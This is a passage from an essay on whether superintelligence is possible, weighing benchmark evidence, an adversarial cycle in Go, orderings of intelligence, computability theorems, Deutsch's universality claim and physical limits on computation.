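A common factor can explain most of the variation between models, but it may not show which of two similar models is better. The figures below, published by Epoch AI for models from 2024 and 2025, include one such pair. The OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of a school mathematics competition, and FrontierMath is a much harder mathematics test. The words in brackets show how much reasoning the model was set to do before answering.

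| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.1 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini (medium) | 142.0 | 78% | 19% |
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | 91% | 27% |

Of the four models, GPT-5 scores highest on both tests and GPT-4o scores lowest. But o3 scores higher than GPT-5 mini on the competition and lower on FrontierMath, so neither is better on both.

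Two leading models of September 2026 also change order depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 per cent with tools, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 per cent. On FrontierMath Erdős, a set of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, Astra solved two and Fable 5.1 solved none. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave both 53 on its combined index in early September. The tie depends on the weights the company chose, and a small change to them could put either model first. By 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 led the same index with 58.

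The result also depends on what counts as the system. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. A model takes the test through a harness, the software that passes information between it and the environment. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness it uses to compare models. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. A rival that scored 80 per cent would rank above the system made up of Astra and the standard harness, but below the one made up of Astra and the other harness.

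The amount of reasoning a model does has a similar effect. Epoch AI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an ECI of 142.5 with a reasoning budget of about 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) and 138.1 without one. GPT-5 mini on its medium setting falls between the two, at 142.0. To rank machines, one therefore has to specify the equipment and running time as well as the model.

These crossings only slightly weaken the ordering arguments, which concern machines far above people. If the common factor holds, a machine that is very far ahead of another on it should do better on almost every test, much as GPT-5 beats GPT-4o. But comparing machines with people requires both to lie on the same scale, and most of these studies compare models only with other models.

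Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on adapted versions of three psychological tests and compared them with small groups of people, none larger than 11. On a pattern-completion test, people got about 44 per cent of the items right when the patterns were text. An earlier study had found that people got 81 per cent right with images. The models generally did better with text than with images. Across the tests, the versions that were hard for people tended to be hard for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro too, and these two models' results correlated with people's as closely as people's did with one another. For the other eight models, the correlation with people's results was near zero or negative. Whether one of those eight ranks above a person could depend on how many of the questions use pictures.

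### A cycle in Go

Games allow a more direct comparison, because two systems can play each other. If system A scores higher than B on a benchmark, and B scores higher than C, then A must also score higher than C. But in a game, A can beat B and B can beat C while C still beats A.

The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than top human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, specifically to play against it. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human amateurs can beat it. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

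No single ranking can fit these results. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, so a ranking would have to place the adversary above the amateurs who beat it. No set of ratings can fit the results either. In the Elo system, which turns game results into ratings, a 97 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so the adversary's record against KataGo would place it that far above a superhuman player. An amateur would then be expected to have almost no chance against it.

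Wang and colleagues found that the same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned to use it without a computer's help and consistently beat such programs with it. Versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack still had the underlying weakness. Whether KataGo is better than a human expert therefore depends partly on whether the expert knows the attack.

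Ranking players on their results against a wide pool of opponents restores an order. The adversary would presumably rank near the bottom, which seems right because it plays badly against almost everyone. But someone has to choose the pool, just as someone has to choose the weights for a list of tasks. The cycle also shows that testing whether each machine in a series can beat its maker isn't enough to check the builder premise. The machines might not be getting better at anything else, just as the adversary beat KataGo despite being far worse at Go overall.

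### Measuring ability in human time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models on a scale with a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. It collects these times for a set of tasks, gives the tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

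Time has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that GPT-5's horizon was about 60 times GPT-4's. That doesn't mean GPT-5 is 60 times as intelligent, because a task may take a person 60 times as long only because it has many more steps of the same kind. The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes and on the choice of a 50 per cent success rate as the standard.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The two methods therefore put models in broadly the same order despite using different kinds of test, though here too the range of release dates makes close agreement easier. Ho and colleagues also found that the best models gained a steady 0.55 units of capability a year, which corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every five months, so progress that looks linear on their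 scale looks exponential on METR's.

Time horizons can no longer be measured precisely near the top of the scale. METR needs enough tasks to estimate the length at which a model fails half the time, including tasks both shorter and longer than that. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so one more success among those 5 would change the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks, and gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

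Some tasks may be impossible for any person, however much time they have. Even if METR added longer tasks to its scale, a machine's success at such tasks could not count towards a horizon, because they have no human completion time. The scale is therefore least informative about the abilities that would most clearly separate a superintelligence from people.

ECI avoids this problem because it doesn't use human completion times, but it still needs tests that some models fail. Its formula never predicts a score of exactly 100 per cent. If a model answered every question on every benchmark correctly, the scores alone would set no upper limit on its estimated capability, since a higher value would always fit slightly better. Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum, but this follows from the formula and is not evidence that intelligence has no maximum.

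### Beyond today's models

The benchmark results support a limited version of the comparison premise. Among recent language models, one factor accounts for much of the variation in scores, and models that are much higher on that factor usually do better across many tests. Whether this pattern would hold for models far more capable than today's depends on what causes it.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In the "deep" case, a single ability affects performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers spend money on improving them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Both cases would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch counts Claude's uneven profile as weak evidence for the contingent case, and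 suggests that the large sums developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. If the contingent case is right, the common factor will last only as long as developers keep improving every ability together.

As Krakauer points out, today's language models also share an architecture and learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and laboratories optimise them for known benchmarks. He also reports a possible sign that models are diverging. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained for extended reasoning began to appear. The later group contained just four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

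A correlation within one group may not hold outside it. People who are good at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but a pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person and has no vocabulary. AlphaGo surpassed human players at Go but could do nothing else. If machines design their successors over many generations, the later ones may differ from today's language models as much as a calculator or AlphaGo differs from a person.

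Language models may be the kind of system that Chalmers's argument requires, one that people can build and whose abilities rise together. Benchmark data give some support for this at the levels researchers have tested. But the abilities would have to keep rising together up to superintelligence, and nobody has measurements from above the tested levels.

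## Whether every level of intelligence has a greater one above it

Measurement could never show that every level of intelligence has a greater one above it, because tests cover only a limited range of levels. The no-top premise therefore needs some other support. If the comparison premise is true and minds form a single order, whether superintelligence follows from "always a greater" depends on what kind of order it is.

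### Three model orders

| Order | Is there a greatest member? | Is there a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ... | No | No |
| The fractions 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... | No | Yes, none of them reaches 1 |
| Players of noughts and crosses, ranked by their worst result | Yes, players who never lose | Yes, the top itself |

Noughts and crosses is a solved game, which means that people know the best move in every position. Two players who make no mistakes always draw. Ranking players by the worst result an opponent can inflict on them gives only two levels, losing and drawing. A child who has memorised the right moves is at the top, and no superintelligence could rank higher. A cleverer player might win more often against careless opponents, but a ranking by results against any given pool of opponents also has a top, because the game allows only a finite number of strategies.

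The premise that there is always a higher level is therefore false for some abilities. Someone can still expect superintelligence, because the highest level can be far above human ability. Chess also has perfect play in principle, but nobody has found it.

The fractions, like the earlier series that never passes 200, show that there can always be a greater level without there being a far greater one. If humans were at 9/10, nothing in the series would be more than about 11 per cent above them.

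The premise rules out a greatest mind, since that mind would need a greater one above it. Every mind can have a greater one above it without any single mind being above all the others, just as everyone can have a mother without any one person being everyone's mother. The premise also requires infinitely many levels, because moving from any mind to greater and greater ones never leads back to an earlier one. If only finitely many different minds are possible, at least one of them has nothing above it.

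An order doesn't record distances, so one could relabel the fractions as whole numbers without changing their order. But if the order also contains the number 1, above all the fractions, no relabelling will move a fraction past it. So one thing can be far above another, whatever the distances, in the sense that an endless series of steps up from the lower one never reaches the higher one.

### Steps that never add up

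Ordinary numbers have no gaps of this kind, because enough steps of a fixed size, however small, will pass any number. It takes just over a billion steps of 0.001 to pass a million. Mathematicians call this the Archimedean property, and Chalmers relies on it when he treats superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence that enough increases will reach.

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, extends the property to things that can't be added or multiplied, using only a relation of being "significantly less" than something. An order is Archimedean in his sense if every endless series in which each member is significantly less than the next eventually passes everything in the order. The real numbers meet this condition when "significantly less" means less by at least some fixed positive amount r. Suppose such a series never passed some number. There would then be a smallest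 number, z, that no member exceeds. Some member would have to be greater than z − r, because otherwise z would not be the smallest such number. But the next member is at least r higher, so it would exceed z, which is a contradiction.

Running times don't meet the condition. Computer scientists compare programs by how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input. In the series n, n², n³ and so on, each term eventually outgrows the one before by any factor. Yet 2ⁿ eventually outgrows all of them, so one can go from n to n² to n³ and so on forever without reaching 2ⁿ. For example, n¹⁰⁰ is vastly larger than 2ⁿ when n is 100, but 2ⁿ has overtaken it by the time n is 1,000.

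Minds might form an order like this if one ranks them first by kind and then by speed, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to sort words that share their first. Every human would rank above every dog, and making a dog think a million times faster would only move it past other dogs.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He calls a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". Such a mind could still be formidable. Vinge imagines prisoners whose captors think a million times more slowly, which would give the prisoners more than 2,700 years to plan during each of the captors' days. "Strong superhumanity" would involve a different kind of mind, though he finds it hard to say what that would be like. He allows that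 a cleverly rewired dog mind might achieve more at high speed, so the obstacle in his example is the dog's design.

Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines the latter as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of his chapter, Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the one between humans and other animals. However, he thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. Unlike a dog's mind, a human-like mind might design a better kind of mind if it were fast enough, so speed could indirectly help it close the gap.

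Ranking minds by kind before speed is an assumption. A very fast dog would be better than a person at catching a ball, so neither would be better at every task. Algorithms allow a more exact comparison. Suppose two programs solve the same problem, one in n² steps and the other in 2ⁿ. In the same time, a computer a million times faster lets the n² program handle inputs a thousand times longer, but lets the 2ⁿ program handle inputs only about 20 symbols longer, because 2²⁰ is about a million. However much faster its computer is, the 2ⁿ program is slower once the inputs are long enough. It may still be faster on short inputs, so the difference in kind appears only on sufficiently large problems.

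If minds form an order of this type, machines could improve significantly forever without reaching superintelligence. Chalmers briefly raises a similar possibility, that some areas of "intelligence space" resemble the inaccessible cardinals of set theory, which are infinite sizes that the usual ways of building larger sets from smaller ones can't reach. He nevertheless thinks that gradual improvements and occasional leaps in design could lead to capacities far beyond those of ordinary humans.

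Alexander proves that no real-number scale can accurately measure a non-Archimedean order, where "accurately" means that two scores differ by at least some fixed amount exactly when the step between them is significant. The scores can still put everything in the right order. For example, faster and faster dogs could score 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and a human could score 1. But the gaps between the dogs' scores would shrink towards zero, and anyone who saw only the scores would think that progress was running out. Signs of diminishing returns can therefore come from the scale itself. Alexander thinks it plausible that machine intelligence is non-Archimedean, but doesn't claim to have shown it. If it is, his theorem provides a concrete objection to measuring intelligence with a real number, which Legg and Hutter complained nobody had given them.

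Alexander uses an example with two buttons to argue that even a very large number can't represent a difference in kind. The red button gives a reward of 1 every time. The blue button gives an infinite reward, but only on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on. If the infinite reward is replaced with a million, the blue button looks better at first. But after its 1,048,576th press, the next reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button would give more than a million in that time. With an infinite reward, the blue button is always the better choice, however long the wait. Alexander concludes that standard reinforcement learning, which trains agents with real-number rewards, probably won't produce artificial general intelligence.

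For the builder argument, Chalmers needs superintelligence to be within reach of a limited number of improvements, perhaps a hundred. It therefore matters less whether a gap is infinite or would just take far more improvements than that, such as a trillion.

### The time hierarchy theorem

Some rankings in computer science provably have no top. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version of the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. According to the theorem, computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For example, there are yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in about n³ steps but that no program can solve in about n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

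The proof uses a contrary program. Its input is the text of another program, P, and it simulates P running on P's own text. If P answers yes, the contrary program answers no, and if P answers no, it answers yes. If it hasn't finished after n³ steps, it stops and answers no. The problem is to match the contrary program's answers on every input. Suppose that some program Q could do this in n² steps. Given the text of Q, the contrary program has time to finish the simulation and give the opposite answer, so Q doesn't match it after all. (If Q's text is too short for the simulation to finish in time, one can lengthen it with meaningless comments.)

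The same argument works for n³, n⁴ and so on without end. But the resulting hierarchy is one of time limits. The contrary program isn't more intelligent than the programs it contradicts, and it takes longer only because it has to simulate them first. A faster computer doesn't move up this hierarchy either, since the theorem ignores constant factors, such as a millionfold increase in speed.

The theorem also depends on inputs of unlimited length. A program could answer any finite list of questions by looking up stored answers in a table, so no finite set of tasks could separate one level of the hierarchy from the next. But the argument for superintelligence works only if higher levels do better on tasks people might actually set.

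### Blum's speedup theorem

Manuel Blum's speedup theorem of 1967 looks more like the no-top premise. For any speedup chosen in advance, there is a problem for which every program that solves it can be replaced by another that is faster by that much. If the chosen speedup is exponential, a program that takes 2ᵗ steps on an input can be replaced by one that takes at most about t, except on a finite number of inputs. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, so the problem has no fastest program.

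Blum constructed such a problem by listing all possible programs and giving each a time allowance, with much smaller allowances further down the list. When a program answers within its allowance, he makes a different answer correct, which rules that program out. Any program that solves the problem must therefore exceed its allowance on almost every input.

To find the correct answers, a solver has to know which programs the construction has already ruled out. The programs near the start of the list take the longest to check because their allowances are the largest. A solver can save this time by storing the facts about the first hundred programs in a table. Storing the facts about the first thousand makes it faster still, and the table can always be extended.

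All these solvers give the same answers, so the order ranks them only by speed on one specially constructed problem. Many ordinary problems don't allow endless speedups. To tell whether a string of n symbols contains an odd number of 1s, a program has to read every symbol, so it needs at least n steps. Even on Blum's problem, the exceptional inputs could include every input anyone will ever try.

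The theorem also guarantees that a better program exists without showing how to find it. Filling in the table requires knowing which early programs the construction will ever rule out, and no program can work that out in every case. Blum later showed that, for large speedups, no general method can turn each solver into the faster one that the theorem guarantees. A designer who knew that a better program existed might still have no reliable way to build it.

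### Legg's theorem about prediction

Prediction is closer to what people mean by intelligence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each symbol before it appears. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Legg gives the predictors unlimited time and memory, and tests them only on sequences that a computer could generate.

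Every predictor still fails on some sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and always making the next symbol the opposite of its guess, so the predictor gets every symbol wrong. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program only adds a few lines to the predictor's code. If the predictor gives probabilities instead of guesses, the program can always choose the symbol rated less likely, and the predictor then does no better than guessing at random.

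Legg uses this result to show that powerful predictors must be complex. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits. It fails on some sequence about as complex as itself, and that sequence must be more complex than a million bits. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least about a million bits. But a complex program can still be a poor predictor, and a very simple one can learn some complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complex its beginning.

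Every predictor has a better one above it, though this doesn't follow immediately from the fact that every predictor fails on some sequence. Reversing all of a predictor's guesses produces one that succeeds on the sequence where the original failed, but fails on everything the original could learn. Combining the two gives a better predictor. The combination counts the mistakes that the original and its reverse would have made so far, and follows whichever has made fewer. On any sequence that one of them can learn, the other keeps making mistakes, so the combination eventually settles on the right one. It therefore learns everything the original learns and at least one more sequence.

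One can then combine the new predictor with its own reverse, and repeat this forever. So there is always a greater computable predictor, if predictors are ranked by the sequences they can learn. This ranking needs no weights, because each new predictor can learn every sequence the last one could, and more.

But the improvements can be very small. Suppose we start with the predictor that always guesses 0. Combining it with its reverse gives a predictor that guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. It learns sequences that end in endless 0s or endless 1s, but gets every symbol of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on wrong. A second round of improvement gives a predictor that learns that sequence as well. The argument doesn't show that further rounds would make the predictor good at predicting anything people care about.

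The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal method of prediction, on which AIXI is based, that learns every computable sequence. No computer can run it, so it is outside the order of computable predictors and above all of them, just as 1 is greater than every fraction below 1.

Of the orders in the three theorems, Legg's is the closest to the one the argument for superintelligence needs, but it ranks programs whether or not a machine could run them. Learning all sequences up to a higher level of complexity takes a more complex program, and a machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of those has none of the others above it. The no-top premise would then hold for all possible programs but not for the ones the machine could run. Legg also found that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians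 can prove about predictors. Better predictors exist, but people may be unable to prove how good they are.

### Whether people have already reached the top kind

The physicist David Deutsch denies that there are kinds of mind above the human one. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. On this view, a machine could think faster and remember more than people, but it couldn't have an idea that people couldn't understand.

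Deutsch compares this with the development of computers. Early calculating machines could each do only certain kinds of calculation. But a machine with a few basic operations and enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run, so there is no more general kind of computer to build. Deutsch calls such a change a jump to universality. A passage by him in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, shows that he expects AI to arrive by such a jump. He writes there that a chatbot that gets better at imitating people comes no closer to being able to think. If he is right, this is another case in which a series of improvements never reaches the intended result.

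There is a strong case that computational ability has a maximum. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no intelligent machine will ever compute a function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't. As far as physicists know, a quantum computer could simulate any physical system, including any intelligent machine. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time. If machines are ranked by which functions they could compute with unlimited time and memory, ordinary computers are already at the top. A superintelligence could at best tie with them, just as a player can at best tie with a perfect opponent at noughts and crosses.

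This doesn't establish that people are universal explainers, because being able to compute something isn't the same as understanding it. On the forum LessWrong, alanf, who defends Deutsch, also treats the claims about computing and understanding as separate. He argues that if people learn how to write artificial general intelligences, they will be able to simulate them. Any limit on human understanding would then have to come from something other than memory or processing speed.

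But a person can carry out a simulation without understanding it. They could follow a program's instructions with pencil and paper and have no idea what the program was for. At one step a second, they would also need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of work by a machine that performs a million billion steps a second.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch whether everyone can explain whatever the smartest people can. The interviewer cited a literacy survey that put between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans at the lowest level, where people can't total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those people could have created the theory of quantum computing. People may fail such tasks because they lack education or interest, so the survey doesn't refute Deutsch. But if he can attribute every failure to a lack of time, knowledge or interest, it is hard to see what evidence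 would count against his claim.

The best reply to Deutsch is that differences in speed and memory are enough to make one intelligence greater than another. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which people don't have. A finite memory limits which concepts and theories a mind can entertain, so a quantitative limit is in effect a qualitative one. Deutsch's defenders can answer that people extend their memories with paper and computers. But understanding a theory involves seeing how its parts fit together, and someone with the whole theory on paper may still be unable to keep enough of it in mind at once to do that.

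Time can limit people in the same way. At a billion steps a second, an n² algorithm takes less than four millionths of a second on an input of length 60, and a 2ⁿ algorithm takes more than 36 years. Fox notes that the difference between two such algorithms can be a lifetime. Deutsch could reply that people can learn the faster algorithm once somebody has discovered it. But if a machine discovered such algorithms centuries before people would have, it would be far ahead of them, even if they could follow each discovery afterwards.

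If Deutsch is right, the no-top premise is false of kinds of mind, but superintelligence remains possible because much greater speed and memory might be enough to meet Bostrom's definition. Deutsch's view also removes an obstacle to the size premise. If people and machines are minds of the same kind, increases in speed and memory could cross any gap between them.

Vinge's example of a sped-up dog is consistent with either view. Deutsch can say that extra speed doesn't help dogs because they never made the jump to universality, while people have made it and have no further jump to make. Vinge takes the difference between dogs and humans as a model for a difference between humans and something greater. One past jump isn't much evidence that another is possible. If no other jump is possible, how far machines could surpass people depends on how much speed and memory physics allows.

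## How much room there is above human beings

An argument for superintelligence needs only the room premise, that levels of intelligence far above the human one are physically possible. Intelligence can have an upper limit, as long as it is far above the human level. In chess, for example, perfect play sets a limit, but the best programs already play far better than any person. Whether the room premise is true depends on physics, which limits what anyone can build, and on tasks, because extra intelligence helps only where a task leaves room to do better.

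Chalmers imagines machines that take two years to design successors that are twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Those successors need one year to design the next generation, which needs six months to design the one after it. If this pattern continued, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule this out. But he thinks human processing is unlikely to be even close to the physical limits, so speed and intelligence could still rise far beyond the human level.

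### Limits on computation

Breaking the laws of physics is one of only two things that Fox is confident no machine will ever do, however intelligent. Those laws limit how fast a computer can run. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinct state to another, and the limit rises with the system's energy. Since E = mc² gives the total energy in a mass, a computer's mass sets its maximum speed. In the 1960s, the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann used similar reasoning to derive a limit of about c²/h, or roughly 10⁵⁰, bits per second per kilogram, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant.

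In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. If it filled one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, which would have to turn all its mass into energy and run at hundreds of millions of degrees.

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match what the brain does. Lloyd's limit is more than 10³⁵ times higher. Even if Carlsmith's figure were a million times too low, the limit would still be more than 10²⁹ times the correct figure.

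Heat sets a more practical limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for more than 6 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations erased a thousand bits, the same power could support over 6,000 times as many operations. Machines can also use more power than a brain, about ten million times as much in a large data centre.

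All these figures count operations, not intelligence. A computer that only added random numbers at Lloyd's limit wouldn't be intelligent. How much extra operations help also depends on the problem. If a program takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of n symbols, 10³⁵ times as many operations would let it handle inputs only about 116 symbols longer.

A limit on computation rules out some methods, such as playing chess by checking every possible game. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. At 10⁵⁰ games a second, checking them all would take 10⁷⁰ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Yet programs on ordinary computers beat world champions, because they check only a tiny fraction of those games. A better method can therefore matter more than a faster machine, and a system with no more computing power than a brain could be more intelligent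 if it used that power better.

### Neurons and circuits

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the parts of a brain with those of a computer.

| | Brain | Computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest rate of basic steps | About 200 a second | About 2 billion a second | 10 million |
| Fastest signals | About 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second (light) | 2.5 million |

Faster signals also allow a larger system. Suppose that any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second. The system can then be at most 60 centimetres across at the speed of nerve signals, and 1,500 kilometres across at the speed of light. Human brains also have a size limit that data centres don't, because a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal.

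These ratios don't show that a machine could think ten million times faster than a person, because a single neuron combines signals from thousands of others, and a circuit may need many steps to do the same work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, and still conclude that a machine could do human-quality thinking about 10,000 times faster than a person. Such a machine would do 30 years of thinking in little more than a day.

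Speed is the best-supported part of the room premise, because it has a clear unit and the physics is well understood. The argument from speed assumes that somebody can make circuits do what neurons do, and it shows room only for what Vinge called a weakly superhuman mind.

### The width of the human range

Yudkowsky has long argued that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they mostly compare humans with one another. In essays from 2008, he contrasted a scale that puts a "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends with one that puts them at almost the same point, with mice and chimpanzees far below and a great deal of room above.

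MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives a genetic argument that humans together occupy only "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. If a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population had each gene, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so evolution would have little chance to favour the combination. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. On this view, Einstein's brain was a slightly better version of the same design as everyone else's.

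If all humans share one design, the differences between them reveal little about what other designs could do. So even if the cleverest people aren't far above the rest, it doesn't follow that machines can't be far above people. But the argument doesn't show how much better other designs could be. Human intelligence could span a narrow range and still be near the highest level possible.

Whether the human range is small also depends on how one measures it. In chess, the distance from an amateur to the best human was large when measured by how long engineers took to cross it. Mac Hack became the first program to beat a person in a chess tournament in 1967, and Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. But the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, went from random moves to far beyond the best humans in three days of training.

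### Tasks with ceilings

Even a mind with vast speed and memory could do little better than a human at some tasks. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The human champion Marion Tinsley had lost only a handful of games in about 45 years, so a superintelligence would probably have drawn with him most of the time. Some chess positions leave even less room for improvement. With a king and queen against a lone king, a beginner who has learned the method can beat any opponent.

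Weather forecasting has a ceiling because the atmosphere is chaotic, which means small differences grow into large ones. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a good forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in detail then adds less time than the last, so even endless improvements might not extend forecasts past a fixed limit. Meteorologists often put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks, although some think it's longer.

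A ceiling on one task isn't necessarily a ceiling on the goal behind it. Someone who can't forecast rain a month ahead can still build a roof to stay dry. Showing that extra intelligence is useless for a goal would require showing that every way of reaching it has a ceiling near the human level, which is much harder than finding one task that does.

### Chess at odds

Intelligence is also less useful if an opponent with more resources can always win. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece, which tests how far skill can make up for having less material. By the usual values, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally begins with 39 points.

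In 2007, the program Rybka gave grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest an extra pawn in each game and beat him 5.5 to 2.5. In 2016, the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, 2.5 to 1.5 in a match with several kinds of handicap. Versions of Leela Chess Zero trained to play with a handicap have since beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, which is about 8 per cent of the usual material. These programs choose moves that lead to positions people find difficult, rather than simply the moves that would be best against a perfect opponent.

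Skill can't make up for everything. A player with only a king can never give checkmate, and a careful grandmaster with an extra queen should beat any program. But chess may understate what intelligence can do elsewhere, because both sides know every legal move. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky points out that people in 1517 wouldn't have recognised a design for an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know how pressure affects temperature. A more intelligent opponent could similarly use a move that the other side didn't know existed. Chess may also overstate the advantage of intelligence, because it lacks the luck and hidden information that often give a weaker side a chance.

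### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark and consists of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent, and Epoch thought AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

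GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 per cent, a record when Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7, leaving 43. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the new version, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Two of the problems are public, so that score matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private ones. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had ever solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, found Astra's solution close to his own, whereas earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts.

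OpenAI, which makes Astra, paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it. At the time of the GPT-5.4 test, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the ones OpenAI hadn't seen, so there was no sign that access had helped. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether access helped Astra.

Even a perfect score wouldn't put a machine above all mathematicians, because whoever wrote each problem already knew the answer. It would show unusual breadth, since few people could solve problems at this level in all of number theory, topology and algebraic geometry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as having saturated Tier 4, which means the test can no longer distinguish it from a better model, although mathematics still has harder problems.

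Open problems test whether a machine can do what no person has done. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem and required a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two of the problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none.

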